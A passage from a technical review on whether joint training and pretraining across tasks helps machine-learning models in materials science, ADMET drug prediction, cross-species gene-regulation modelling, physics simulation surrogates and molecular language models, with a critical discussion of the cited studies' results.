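| Resistivity measurements | Hardness R² |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

With 5,000 measurements, the joint model's apparent gain over the separate network's 0.832 disappears with a better baseline, since a network trained from scratch on hardness alone reached 0.868 in another of Kang's experiments. Pretraining on resistivity didn't help either (0.860). Removing the imbalance stopped the harm but produced no benefit, so the resistivity data contained little that helped predict hardness.

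Gradient surgery also improved hardness predictions, raising R² from 0.761 to 0.855 in a joint network with milder task weights, but R² for resistivity fell from 0.874 to 0.852. The joint network still predicted hardness no better than the best network trained on hardness alone.

Kang presents the amorphous task as a success because the jointly trained model found 72% of the amorphous alloys, while the separate network found 62%. However, the joint model's AUROC was lower (0.912 instead of 0.923), so it was no better at ranking alloys. It labelled more alloys as amorphous, which found more true cases but also raised more false alarms. Lowering the separate network's threshold would have a similar effect.

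Kang warns against generalising from a single data set. Kang also cites a study of superalloys that reported a 37.5% improvement from joint training on six properties, all thermodynamic or structural. Joint training may well improve predictions for properties with a common physical cause, even though it doesn't for resistivity and hardness.

### Absorption and toxicity

Drug companies also need to predict how the body processes a drug and what harm the drug might do. These properties are called ADMET, for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. ADMET tests look ideal for joint training because many are expensive and have only a few hundred results.

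Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantum-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning with Learnable Weighting for Pharmacokinetic and Toxicity Prediction* that a joint model beat separately trained ones on 12 of 13 ADMET tasks. The largest gains, around 7% in the score, were on tasks with 475 to 666 molecules. On three tasks with more than 12,000 molecules each, the gains were 1% to 3%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because the joint model also received quantum-chemical information about each molecule and used a new method of weighting the tasks. The separate models were also weak on some tasks. On liver injury, the joint model scored 0.932 and the separate one 0.873, but the best earlier model on the public leaderboard scored 0.925, and the difference between that and the joint model's score is well within the variation between runs. Each task also kept its own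 data split, which favoured joint training in Rodríguez-Pérez and Bajorath's study.

Ahn and colleagues found no average gain in their closer comparison, so training on many assays may help ADMET prediction mostly on tasks with very little data. Few public data sets allow a good test of this. *Multitask finetuning and acceleration of chemical pretrained models* (2025) notes that the best-known collection has separate splits for each task, and that one alternative has only 3,521 molecules. It introduces a benchmark of about 120,000 molecules and 25 measurements, split by groups of similar structures.

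Blind challenges are a stricter test because entrants predict results that the organisers have kept back. In January 2026, the drug company Expansion Rx released data from its own drug programmes for a challenge run by OpenADMET, an open-science project. *Probabilistic Contrastive Pretraining for Multi-task ADME Property Prediction* (2026) uses this data with the organisers' split, training on molecules that chemists made earlier in the programme. Each kind of measurement comes from a single source under very similar conditions, so the data has much less noise than public collections. *Mol-JEPA* (2026) uses nine kinds of measurement from the same challenge, and data from two other recent challenges, because older benchmarks have noisy labels and inconsistent structures.

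A challenge ranking can't show whether joint training caused a good result, because entries also differ in design, outside data and tuning. Testing this would require entering the same model twice, once trained on all the measurements together and once on each separately.

Developers can use both approaches. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), a study of AI agents in drug discovery, describes a prediction service for seven ADMET measurements. The service averages the predictions of two joint neural networks and boosted decision trees, an older method that usually predicts one measurement at a time, and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Its training data has 186,120 results for 156,797 molecules, or about 1.2 per molecule. Because so few molecules were measured twice, the networks have to rely on similar molecules to connect one test with another.

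## Does training on several species improve models of gene regulation?

In the cleanest test, training on both human and mouse data usually helped, though the gains were small. Geneticists already have thousands of measurements on the same human genome, unlike drug companies, which have millions of molecules and few measurements on each. A second species gives a model new DNA to learn from, while a new assay only adds labels to DNA it has already seen.

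### From DNA to laboratory signals

Almost every cell in the body has the same DNA, but liver cells and brain cells use different genes. Proteins called *transcription factors* produce much of this difference by binding to short patterns of DNA letters and turning genes up or down. Many of these patterns lie in *enhancers*, stretches of DNA that can raise a gene's activity from thousands of letters away.

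Laboratories measure the results in several ways:

- CAGE counts the RNA copies that start at each position in the genome, which shows how active each gene is.
- DNase-seq and ATAC-seq find *open chromatin*, the places where DNA is packed loosely enough for proteins to reach it.
- ChIP-seq finds where a particular protein binds, or where histones, the proteins that package DNA, have a particular chemical mark.

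Each experiment produces a *track*, a signal along the whole genome for one assay in one kind of cell. A model takes a stretch of DNA as input and predicts many tracks at once, so each track is a task. To estimate the effect of a mutation, researchers run the model on the DNA with and without the mutation and compare the outputs. This is useful because more than 98% of the genetic variation observed in humans lies outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, where its effects are hard to predict.

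Models of gene regulation usually learn from a single reference genome. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* (2023) explains that each region of that genome is one training example, so the genome's length limits the number of examples. Sequencing more people adds little, because human genomes are nearly identical.

A mouse genome adds much more. Mice and humans have evolved separately for about 90 million years, and their regulatory DNA has changed a great deal. Their transcription factors still bind to nearly the same patterns, because changing the pattern that one protein binds would disrupt thousands of binding sites at once. Mouse DNA therefore provides new examples of mostly the same rules.

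### The human and mouse experiment

Kelley (2020), in *Cross-species regulatory sequence activity prediction*, trained one network on human data, one on mouse data and one on both, using the same design and settings. The human and mouse data together had 6,956 tracks. Each network took 131,072 letters of DNA and predicted the signal in windows of 128 letters. The joint network had a separate final layer for each species and shared everything else.

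Many regions of the human genome descend from the same ancestral DNA as a region of the mouse genome. Kelley kept these matching regions on the same side of the split between training and test data, as careful chemists do with molecules that share a core.

Joint training improved predictions for 94% of the human CAGE tracks and 98% of the mouse ones. The average correlation between predicted and measured signals, where 1 is perfect, rose by 0.013 for human and 0.026 for mouse. Gains on the other assays were smaller, and predictions improved for only 55% of the human tracks from those assays, compared with 96% of the mouse tracks.

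Predictions for mouse may have improved more than those for human because there was less mouse data. ENCODE, the research consortium that supplied most of the tracks, provided 4,506 human experiments and 1,019 mouse ones. Predictions of CAGE may have improved more than those of the other assays because the gene activity it measures depends on distant DNA in complicated ways. The joint network relied more than the human-only network on DNA over 10,000 letters from the start of a gene.

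Joint training also helped identify disease-linked mutations, but only slightly. Kelley used the networks' predictions to separate 660 of these mutations from similar control mutations. The human-only network's predictions gave an AUROC of 0.810, and the joint network's human predictions gave 0.817, a transfer gain of about 4%. On 1,524 variants linked to common traits and diseases, the AUROC rose from 0.800 to 0.803, a transfer gain of 1.5%.

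### More sequences or more labels?

Mouse data adds both new DNA sequences and new tracks, and either could explain the gain. To separate the two, Kelley trained more networks with up to half of the human tracks removed, and their performance did not fall. The new mouse sequences are therefore a more likely cause of the gain than the extra tracks.

This is an argument by elimination, since the test changed only the number of human tracks. Adding mouse DNA with only a few tracks would test the effect of the sequences directly. The result also applies only where labels are plentiful, so the human labels may still have improved predictions for the 1,019 mouse experiments.

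Extra assays helped the drug-discovery networks of Ramsundar and colleagues, but each assay covered a different, incomplete set of molecules. A genomic track covers the whole genome, and many tracks resemble one another, so the second thousand tracks probably help a model much less than the first thousand.

### Where joint training did harm

Predictions for H3K9me3, a histone mark found on tightly packed, silent DNA, became slightly worse on average. Cells use this mark to silence repetitive DNA, and humans and mice have different repeats. Kelley suggests that this is why the mouse examples didn't help.

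The human-only network also did better on a disproportionate number of ChIP-seq tracks from two cancer cell lines, K562 and MCF-7. There may be no equivalent mouse cells for the network to learn from. Cancer cells also accumulate mutations, so their DNA differs from the reference genome that the network takes as input. When Kelley repeated the training, the network trained on both species did worse on mostly the same tracks, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the difference.

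### Using mouse outputs for human DNA

A network with mouse outputs can take human DNA as input and estimate how that DNA would behave in a mouse cell. Kelley compared such estimates with measured human gene activity in the cerebellum, the liver and a type of immune cell. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.75 for the network's human outputs. A network trained only on mouse data gave similar results.

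Much of that 0.73 comes from predicting which genes are active everywhere. After Kelley removed each gene's average activity across tissues, the correlation for matching tissues fell to 0.40. For mismatched tissues, such as mouse liver and human cerebellum, it was near zero or negative. The network had therefore learned something specific to each tissue, but much less than you would infer from the 0.73 alone.

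The mouse outputs matter most for experiments that nobody can do on people. The data included mouse livers sampled over 24 hours and mouse hearts at early stages of development. Both helped explain how genetic variants affect gene activity in adult human tissue, even after Kelley accounted for the human tracks. Equivalent human data doesn't exist, so there is no model trained only on human data to compare with on these tasks.

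Researchers also transfer predictions in the other direction. *Leveraging human-trained neural networks for cross-species chromatin regulation annotations* (2026) uses the human outputs of a later model, Enformer, to annotate other genomes, including the seabass genome.

### Enformer, Borzoi and AlphaGenome

Later models kept the second species in their training data and took much longer inputs. *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) introduced Enformer, which takes about 197,000 letters of DNA and can use DNA up to 100,000 letters from a gene. Borzoi takes 524,000 letters and was also trained on data from several species, according to *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction* (2026).

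*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that takes a million letters of DNA as input. It was trained on 5,930 human and 1,128 mouse tracks covering 11 kinds of output. AlphaGenome beat the strongest outside model on 22 of 24 tests of predicting tracks, and matched or beat it on 25 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of mutations.

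AlphaGenome outperformed several specialist models. Its correlation with measured data was 6.3% higher than that of Orca, which predicts the 3D folding of DNA, and 15% higher than that of ProCapNet, which predicts where genes start producing RNA. But it did worse than Pangolin, a specialist in *splicing*, the process by which cells cut segments out of RNA and join the rest. Pangolin scored 0.54 on a laboratory test of mutations that disrupt splicing and AlphaGenome scored 0.51, where 1 is perfect.

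One generalist model therefore beat most of the specialists at their own tasks, but the comparisons weren't matched. ProCapNet, for instance, takes at most 10,000 letters of DNA as input. For the mutation tests, Avsec and colleagues also trained the final model to copy an ensemble of other networks, which improved its accuracy.

A classifier that combined AlphaGenome's predictions for all kinds of assay identified variants that change gene activity better than one that used only its RNA predictions. Having many outputs in one model could help in this way even if joint training had improved none of the individual predictions.

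Avsec and colleagues list ablations that change the input length, the resolution, the copying step and the mixture of assays one at a time, but they list none for the second species. Kelley's smaller experiment is therefore still the better evidence on the effect of adding mouse data.

### Pretraining on raw DNA from many species

Other models pretrain on raw DNA without laboratory signals, by predicting missing or upcoming letters, much as language models do with text. Adding species is easy because it requires only their genomes. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) compared 40 genomic models on 100 tasks. They froze each model's weights, trained a simple classifier on its outputs, and scored the classifier with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

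Models pretrained on many species beat human-only models in all five categories of mainly human tasks that Ledneva and colleagues examined. But the multispecies models tended to be larger, with a median of 300 million weights compared with 85 million, and larger models generally scored higher. The researchers therefore also compared six pairs of models with the same type of network, the same way of dividing DNA into tokens, and sizes within a factor of two. The table shows the advantage of multispecies pretraining in both comparisons.

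| Task category | All multispecies and human-only models | Six matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Open chromatin | +0.096 | +0.076 |
| Histone marks | +0.076 | +0.017 |
| Regulatory elements | +0.056 | +0.003 |
| Enhancers | +0.051 | +0.005 |
| Transcription factor binding | +0.028 | −0.003 |

The advantage mostly disappears in the matched pairs, except on open chromatin, a category with only one task. Across all 13 categories, the matched advantage averages 0.018. This figure is uncertain because four of the six pairs are combinations of the same four models, and the other two pairs gave opposite results, +0.071 and −0.051.

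Which DNA a model trains on may matter more than how many species it comes from. Of two models with 3 billion weights each, the one pretrained on selected genes from animals, plants and other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) outperformed the one pretrained on a broad multispecies collection by 0.063. That gap is over three times the average benefit of adding species, but it comes from a single pair of models.

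Enformer, with only 252 million weights, came first in these tests on transcription factor binding, enhancers and regulatory elements, ahead of models with up to 7 billion weights. Training on laboratory signals probably taught it things that are hard to learn from raw DNA alone. But when the classifier had only ten labelled examples per task, Enformer fell from first to 34th on enhancers.

### Plants and bacteria

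Models pretrained only on human DNA did poorly on plant tasks. They averaged 0.164 at identifying a type of plant RNA that doesn't code for protein, compared with 0.307 for multispecies models and 0.347 for plant models. LucaOne, a multispecies model with 2 billion weights, had the best score, 0.508.

Ledneva and colleagues call the human-only result negative transfer, but they didn't test whether adding human DNA to a plant model's training data made the model worse. The models also differ in size. The human-only group includes models with only 2 million weights, while the two plant models have 225 million and 1 billion.

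Bacterial DNA transferred even less well. Evo-1, a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on bacteria and similar organisms, came last of the 40 models overall, far behind a human-only model with 86 million. It did worst where the biology differs most, as in finding splice sites, where it scored 0.160 and the best model scored 0.652. Bacteria lack the machinery that splices RNA in animals and plants. Evo-1 did much better at telling protein-coding DNA from other DNA, scoring 0.719 to the leader's 0.904, probably because the code for proteins is nearly universal. Almost all of the tasks concern eukaryotes, so the ranking is weak evidence of how Evo-1 performs on bacteria.

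### How related should the species be?

A second species is most useful if its DNA is different enough to provide new examples and its proteins are similar enough for the same DNA patterns to have the same effects. A closer relative has more similar proteins but provides fewer new examples. Kelley expects primates to match human tissues more closely than mice do, but to add less new sequence.

Adding more mammals did help in *Semi-supervised learning improves regulatory sequence prediction with unlabeled sequences* (Mourad, 2023). The networks trained on labelled human DNA and the matching regions from up to 22 other mammals, 12 of them primates, without any laboratory data for those species. Their predictions of where the protein CTCF binds improved steadily as the number of genomes grew. Area under the precision-recall curve, a score that suits rare events such as binding, rose from 0.224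 to 0.272 with a simple network and from 0.544 to 0.597 with a deeper one.

Part of this gain may not come from transfer. Mourad's network also receives the other mammals' DNA when it makes a prediction, so unlike the human-only network, it can use the fact that evolution has preserved a pattern. The experiment also doesn't separate the contribution of the primates from that of more distant mammals such as the cow and the opossum.

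The gains varied by protein, even though the species were the same for each. The score for NANOG, a transcription factor active in embryonic stem cells, fell from 0.060 to 0.055, and Mourad notes that its binding sites may not be well conserved. As with H3K9me3 and splicing, the benefit depends on whether the species share the process that the model has to predict, and evolutionary distance is only a rough guide to that.

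Experiments in yeast avoid the trade-off. Researchers have inserted large stretches of other organisms' genomes into yeast cells and measured the RNA produced from them. The inserted DNA can be very different from yeast's own, but yeast proteins still act on it. In *ExoShorkie*, Mandl and Orenstein (2026) fine-tuned an existing yeast model on several of these data sets and report significantly better predictions.

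## Does pretraining across many physical systems pay off?

Pretraining on many physical systems usually helps when a new system has only a few simulations to train on. In the best-controlled study, a specialist model was more accurate for the same training compute when its system had plenty of data. Physics ought to suit joint training even better than gene regulation does, because air moving past a car and water moving past a submarine obey the same equations, while humans and mice share most but not all of their regulatory machinery.

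### Predicting the next state of a system

Engineers simulate a fluid by dividing space into cells and calculating how the pressure, velocity and other quantities in each cell change over many small time steps. This can be very slow. A small set of public simulations of giant stars took about 10 million hours of processor time. A network trained on such simulations can serve as a fast substitute, often called a *surrogate*.

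One of the largest is Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion weights that McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2026) describe in the paper of the same name. It makes a prediction as follows:

1. It takes six recent snapshots of the system, or three if the system is three-dimensional. Each snapshot is a grid of values for every *field*, such as pressure or velocity.
2. It divides each field by that field's typical size in those snapshots.
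3. The transformer predicts how much each value will change by the next snapshot, measured against the typical size of recent changes.
4. Walrus converts this back to the original units and adds it to the latest snapshot.
5. The new snapshot joins the input, and the process repeats.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressure in recent snapshots has a typical size of 200 and usually changes by about 4 from one snapshot to the next. If the transformer outputs 0.5 at one location, the predicted change there is 0.5 × 4 = 2. This scaling lets the transformer work with numbers of moderate size whether the system is a star or a water pipe.

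A chain of such predictions is called a *rollout*. Errors build up along it because each prediction becomes part of the next input.

### Why mixing systems is hard

Rescaling the numbers solves only part of the problem. In *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2026) point out that a general model of fluids would have to cover both channel flows at scales of micrometres and milliseconds and weather at scales of kilometres and hours. The same starting state can also develop differently under different physical laws, so a model needs either a full description of the system or enough recent history to infer the system's behaviour.

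Most of the models here rely on past snapshots of a system. When Wiesner and colleagues varied the number of input snapshots, errors were largest with one, fell most when a second was added, and fell less with each further snapshot. That makes sense, since a single snapshot of a fluid shows little about how fast it is moving or how viscous it is.

Simulations also save their snapshots at different intervals, so a step might be a millisecond in one data set and a minute in another. Both groups vary the interval at random during training, so the network has to infer how fast events unfold from the snapshots.

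Data sets also differ in resolution and number of dimensions. McCabe and colleagues treat a two-dimensional simulation as a thin, randomly oriented sheet in three-dimensional space. They rotate the velocities with the sheet, so a fluid flowing along it still does. To handle different resolutions, Walrus changes the size of the patches it cuts each snapshot into, so that fine and coarse grids produce about the same number of patches.

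The patches also cause errors. Walrus compresses each patch into a list of numbers, and fine detail lost in the compression reappears as a false, coarser pattern that lines up with the patch edges. In a long rollout, this pattern can grow until it swamps the prediction. *Patch jittering* counters this by shifting the whole snapshot a random distance before cutting it up, then shifting the result back. The false pattern depends on where the cuts fall, so it averages out over many random shifts, while the real signal doesn't change. McCabe and colleagues prove this for a simplified network.

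Walrus uses only one random shift per step, so it gets no exact cancellation, but jittering still reduced long-rollout error on 16 of 19 data sets, with a median reduction of 54%. For sound waves in a maze, the error fell from 1.07 to 0.34, where a model that predicted the average value everywhere would score about 1. For a heavy fluid sinking through a light one, it fell only from 7.52 to 7.11, so the forecast was useless with or without jittering.

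### Walrus and its rivals

Multiple Physics Pretraining (MPP), from 2023, was an early attempt to train one network to forecast several nonlinear systems. It rescales each stretch of simulation by its own statistics and uses only the input weights for the fields in a given system. Walrus uses both techniques, adds three-dimensional data and trains on 19 data sets covering astrophysics, geoscience, plasmas, acoustics and several kinds of fluid.

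McCabe and colleagues compared Walrus with MPP and two other pretrained physics models, Poseidon and DPOT. They fine-tuned all four on systems from outside Walrus's pretraining data, using 500,000 examples each. Walrus had the lowest error on every system. On average, its error was 64% lower for a single step, 56% lower for short rollouts and 48% lower for medium ones.

They also tested Walrus on the 19 data sets used in pretraining, fine-tuning a separate copy on each. To keep the comparison fair, they trained each competing model on as many examples of a data set as Walrus had seen in pretraining and fine-tuning combined, about 4.5 million for a two-dimensional system. Walrus's single-step error was 52% lower on average. For steps 20 to 60, its advantage shrank to 6%, and it had the lowest error on only 12 of the 19 data sets.

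The competing models did best on physics that suited their design or training. DPOT beat Walrus on long forecasts of some sound waves, probably because it represents a field as a sum of waves. Poseidon, which had trained mostly on closely related problems, was competitive on gases with shock waves.

Every baseline started from weights pretrained on several systems, so none is a tuned specialist. DPOT comes closest, with 1.2 billion weights and millions of examples of a single system, but its design differs from Walrus's in many ways, including the lack of jittering. The comparison therefore shows that Walrus is a better starting point than earlier models, but not how a network with Walrus's design would perform if trained on only one system.

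### What the Walrus ablation adds

A smaller experiment does include networks without pretraining. McCabe and colleagues pretrained two versions of a model half the size of Walrus on eight two-dimensional data sets, one with the random orientations and time intervals and one with the data as it came. They trained a third version from scratch on each new task.

The plain version had the lower error on the pretraining data, but the version with varied data did better than both of the others on new tasks. Choosing by pretraining error alone would have led to the worse model for new tasks. The plain and varied versions used the same eight data sets, so the experiment supports varying how a model receives its data more than it supports adding further systems.

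The result was less favourable on a new three-dimensional task. Pretraining on two-dimensional data helped slightly when there were very few three-dimensional examples, but it could hurt as their number grew. Because the network had the same design with and without pretraining, this harm fits Wang's definition of negative transfer. As with the camera photographs, the effect depended on the amount of target data. The full Walrus, which had pretrained on three-dimensional systems, did far better on this task. It was also twice as large and had trained on more data sets, so the three-dimensional data may not explain all of the improvement.

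Accuracy on these benchmarks also doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful to a scientist. Walrus reproduced the overall motion in the aftermath of a neutron-star merger but gave wrong estimates of how many heavy elements form, one of the things astrophysicists want from such a simulation.

### GPhyT: a comparison of designs

Wiesner and colleagues trained their model, GPhyT (General Physics Transformer), on 1.8 terabytes of two-dimensional simulations from seven data sets, including flow around obstacles, heat convection, shock waves, and water pushing air out of a porous material. Its transformer predicts how fast each value is changing, and a standard numerical formula uses that rate to compute the next snapshot.

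On test data from the same seven sets, its median error was about one-seventh that of DPOT, the next-best model. It had the lowest error on every set except the shock waves. Wiesner and colleagues trained all the models on the same mixture of data, so the test compares network designs fairly. But it can't show whether training on seven systems beats training on one, because no model in the test was trained on just one.

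Model design mattered a great deal. Along with each snapshot, GPhyT receives a calculation of how sharply every field varies in space and time. Without those inputs, its error in long rollouts was nearly ten times as large. An ordinary image-processing network, used as a simple baseline, also beat both Poseidon and MPP. Physics models can therefore perform very differently even when their training data is equally broad.

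GPhyT's more interesting result is on systems it never trained on. Without fine-tuning it, Wiesner and colleagues tested it on flows with unfamiliar boundaries and on two new kinds of physics, supersonic flow and a turbulent layer of cooling gas. Averaged over all of these, GPhyT was the only model whose error in a 24-step rollout stayed below the error from predicting the average of the image. This is a weak baseline, and GPhyT's errors were much higher on the new kinds of physics than on familiar systems. There is also no specialist model to compare it with on these systems. Wiesner and colleagues say that none of the models is accurate enough to replace a numerical solver.

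### Experts and joint models on steady flows

*Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* (Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison missing from both papers. CFD stands for computational fluid dynamics. The models predict steady flow, such as the settled pattern of air around a car at constant speed, rather than a sequence of snapshots. Each model receives the object's shape, the flow's speed relative to the speed of sound, and the angle at which the flow meets the object. It predicts the pressure and friction on the surface, and the pressure and velocity in the surrounding fluid.

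Zhou and colleagues pretrained on three data sets of cars and three of wings. To make these comparable, they converted the pressures to a *pressure coefficient*:

pressure coefficient = (pressure − surrounding pressure) / (½ × density × speed²)

The denominator of the pressure coefficient is about 530 pascals for a car in a 30-metre-per-second airflow and about 52,500 pascals for a wing at 300 metres per second. The pressure rise at the front, where the air comes to a stop, is nearly a hundred times greater on the wing, but the coefficient is close to 1 in both cases. Fluid dynamics already has this kind of conversion, but there is no equivalent for putting a liver test and a skin test on a common scale.

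The researchers trained a separate expert model on each data set and joint models on two, four and six of them. Every model had the same design and 32 million weights, and all trained for 100,000 steps except the joint model in the table's last column, which trained for 600,000. The table shows each model's average error on shapes it had not trained on, as a share of the size of the true values.

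| Data set (simulations) | Expert | Joint, two sets | Joint, four sets | Joint, six sets | Joint, six sets, 6× steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerNet++, cars (8,000) | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.164 | 0.174 | 0.150 |
| Emmi Wing (about 30,000) | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| WindsorML, simplified cars (355) | 0.067 | – | 0.072 | 0.075 | 0.069 |
| Double-Delta, delta wings (2,448) | 0.057 | – | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.063 |
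| DrivAerML, cars (500) | 0.048 | – | – | 0.134 | 0.073 |
| SuperWing (28,856) | 0.047 | – | – | 0.082 | 0.041 |

At equal size and compute, the joint model did worse on every data set than an expert trained on that set alone, and its results on each set worsened as the number of sets grew. With six sets, the transfer gain ranged from −12% on WindsorML to −179% on DrivAerML.

The ordinary six-set model did worse than the experts partly because it drew each training batch from one of the sets, so it spent only about a sixth of its steps on each. A six-set model trained for 600,000 steps spent about as many on each set as the expert did. It used as much training compute as the six experts together, but had a sixth of their combined weights. Its average error was 0.071, compared with 0.065 for the experts and 0.100 for the ordinary six-set model. Increasing the network to 121 million weights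 without adding steps helped less, giving an average error of 0.080.

Even with the longer training, the joint model was worse than the expert on four of the six sets. It was 13% better on SuperWing. Its gain on Emmi Wing is too small to mean much, because figures for the same models differ by up to 0.002 in the study's tables.

Positive transfer on SuperWing is surprising because it is one of the largest datasets. But each training step used a single simulation, so the SuperWing expert went through its data only three or four times. It may have been undertrained, and extra training on the wings in Emmi Wing could have made up for that. An expert trained for longer might catch up.

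The loss on DrivAerML is harder to explain. That dataset uses the same basic car as DrivAerNet++ but a more detailed method of simulating turbulence, so nearly identical shapes can have different correct answers. To test whether this confuses a joint model, Zhou and colleagues trained one on similar cars from both datasets. It did as well without a label for the source as with one (an error of 0.109), apparently because it could infer the source from small differences in the shapes or in how the data represents them.

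Missing information does increase a model's error when nothing in the input reveals it. In another test, the researchers hid the angle at which a delta wing met the air, and the error was 0.450, compared with 0.068 when the model received the angle. Supplying a solved example at the same angle reduced the error to 0.076. The example lets the model infer the angle, just as recent snapshots let Walrus infer hidden information.

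### What the joint model gained on new shapes

The joint model did much better on data sets outside its pretraining. Zhou and colleagues held back four: a simplified car body, a submarine, a combat drone and a passenger plane with its wing flaps extended. They fine-tuned every model for 400 steps on two, four or eight simulations from each set. The table compares the joint model, pretrained on six sets, with a network trained from scratch and with the expert that did best on each target.

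| Held-out data set | Scratch, 2 simulations | Best expert, 2 | Joint, 2 | Scratch, 8 simulations | Best expert, 8 | Joint, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified car | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Submarine | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Combat drone | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Passenger plane | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Pretraining on any flow data accounts for most of the improvement over the network trained from scratch. With two simulations, pretraining on six datasets instead of the best single one reduced the error on the simplified car and the submarine by about 30%, but it did little for the passenger plane and nothing for the drone. With eight simulations, it no longer helped on the submarine either.

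Comparing the joint model with the best expert favors the experts, though, because nobody would know in advance which one to choose. The best expert was WindsorML for the simplified car, Double-Delta for the plane and, unexpectedly, DrivAerML's road cars for the submarine. With two simulations, starting from the SuperWing expert gave an error of 0.24 on the simplified car, twice the joint model's. A company that works on many kinds of vehicle may value a single reliable starting point more than a small gain on any one of them.

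The network trained from scratch is a weak baseline because it had only 400 training steps, whereas each expert had 100,000. When Zhou and colleagues allowed 4,000 steps, the joint model needed four to eight simulations to match a network trained from scratch on 64. That is still a large saving when simulations are expensive, and they say generating the passenger-plane data cost millions of dollars. They did not train a specialist on any of the four new datasets for as long as the experts, so the saving could be smaller for a company willing to spend more on training.

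Without fine-tuning, the joint model was unreliable. Its error on the simplified car was 0.31, the lowest of any model, but its error on the passenger plane was 0.90, worse than the 0.81 of a network with random weights. The plane's large flaps make the air break away from the wing, which may be too unlike anything in the six pretraining sets. Even after fine-tuning on eight simulations, an error of 0.33 is a third of the size of the values the model has to predict.

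These results also depend on knowing the average and spread of each field in the new data set, which a company with two simulations wouldn't know accurately. When the researchers repeated the experiment with fixed scales, which don't require this information, the joint model was best or tied for best in 15 of 16 cases. Two other network designs gave broadly the same pattern.

Increasing the number of pretraining sets from two to four to six generally lowered the error on the held-out sets. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more varied data is the best way to improve such models. However, the step from two to four added WindsorML and Double-Delta, the sets most similar to the simplified car and the passenger plane, so the improvement could come from that similarity and not from variety. Adding sets that resemble none of the targets would help to separate these explanations.

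Longer training and larger networks reduced error much more reliably on the six familiar datasets than on the new ones, where they sometimes increased it before fine-tuning. As with Walrus, pretraining error predicted transfer poorly.

### What a physics model forgets

Fine-tuning also has a drawback, because it changes the weights that store what the model has already learned. *Frozen in Time* (Mian, Cranmer and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Walrus by fine-tuning it on simulated flow past a cylinder, where swirls break away from alternate sides, and then on laboratory measurements of the same flow. Experimenters had filmed tiny particles drifting in the fluid and calculated its velocity from their movement.

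After 20 passes through the simulated cylinder data, Walrus's single-step error on some of its pretraining data sets was around 30 times higher. Others barely changed:

| Pretraining data set | Error before | Error after, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Waves along a staircase-shaped surface | 0.0011 | 34.9× |
| Shallow water on a rotating planet | 0.0007 | 28.5× |
| Sound waves in a maze | 0.0394 | 10.3× |
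| Shear flow | 0.0077 | 2.2× |
| Magnetised fluid | 0.1234 | 1.07× |

The largest ratios exaggerate the damage because Walrus was almost perfect on the staircase and planet data to begin with. The largest absolute increase in error was 0.37, on the maze.

Mian and colleagues found that two measurements, both available before any fine-tuning, explained 82% of the variation in absolute damage across ten data sets. The first was how much a system changes between snapshots, because the model has little to forget about a system that hardly changes. The second was how similar the model's internal representation of a system was to its representation of the cylinder. The sound-wave data sets were the most similar and among the most damaged, while the magnetised fluid was the least similar and almost undamaged.

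This is the opposite of joint training, where related tasks tend to help each other. If two systems use the same features, training on both at once can improve those features, but later training on only one can overwrite them. Ten data sets is a small sample, so the 82% may not hold for other systems.

Walrus divides each input by its own typical size, which lets it mix very different systems. On the laboratory data, this rescaling caused a further problem by making the forecasts almost still. Mian and colleagues suspect that the typical size shrinks during a rollout on unfamiliar data. Dividing by a fixed value for the whole data set solved this, and the model then learned to forecast the real swirls, but its error on the simulated cylinder rose from 0.045 to 0.377.

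Mixing in a little of the old data, known as *replay*, prevented most of that loss. When simulations made up just 1% of the training data, the error on the simulated cylinder stayed below 0.13. Mian and colleagues tested replay only on that task, so they don't know whether it would also preserve accuracy on the sound waves and the planet.

A laboratory that needs only the cylinder can ignore the forgetting and keep a copy of the original weights for other work. It would then have a set of specialized models, each fine-tuned from the same weights, which is also how McCabe and colleagues tested Walrus on its pretraining data. The forgetting matters for anyone who wants a single set of weights to keep learning new systems without losing the old ones.

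## Does learning natural language help with molecules and biological sequences?

In one controlled comparison, a small network designed better-scoring drug candidates when it started from a language model's weights, but keeping ordinary text in its later training made the designs worse. Models for molecules and proteins can draw on far more pretraining data than the physics models in the previous section, which learned from simulations that take a lot of computing to produce. This is because chemists and biologists write molecules and proteins as strings of letters, and a network that predicts the next word in a sentence can also predict the next letter in a protein.

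Three questions are easy to confuse: whether weights pretrained on text are a better start than random weights, whether a model should keep training on text while it learns science, and whether general language models beat models specialised for science. A general model can perform better than a specialised one for reasons unrelated to transfer from text to molecules.

### Writing science as strings

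The evidence on the first two questions comes from LOGOS, a family of models built at Alibaba and Renmin University and described in *Speaking the Language of Science* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). LOGOS represents a protein as a string with one letter per amino acid, and a small molecule in SMILES, a notation in which ethanol is CCO. Extra tokens mark where each object begins and ends and what kind of object it is.

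Markers can also express relationships. For a chemical reaction, the string lists the starting molecules, a marker for the direction, and then the products. For a drug bound to a protein, it gives the protein, with the amino acids of its *binding pocket* (where the drug attaches) marked, followed by the drug's SMILES. To design a new drug, LOGOS receives the protein part of such a string and predicts the rest one token at a time.

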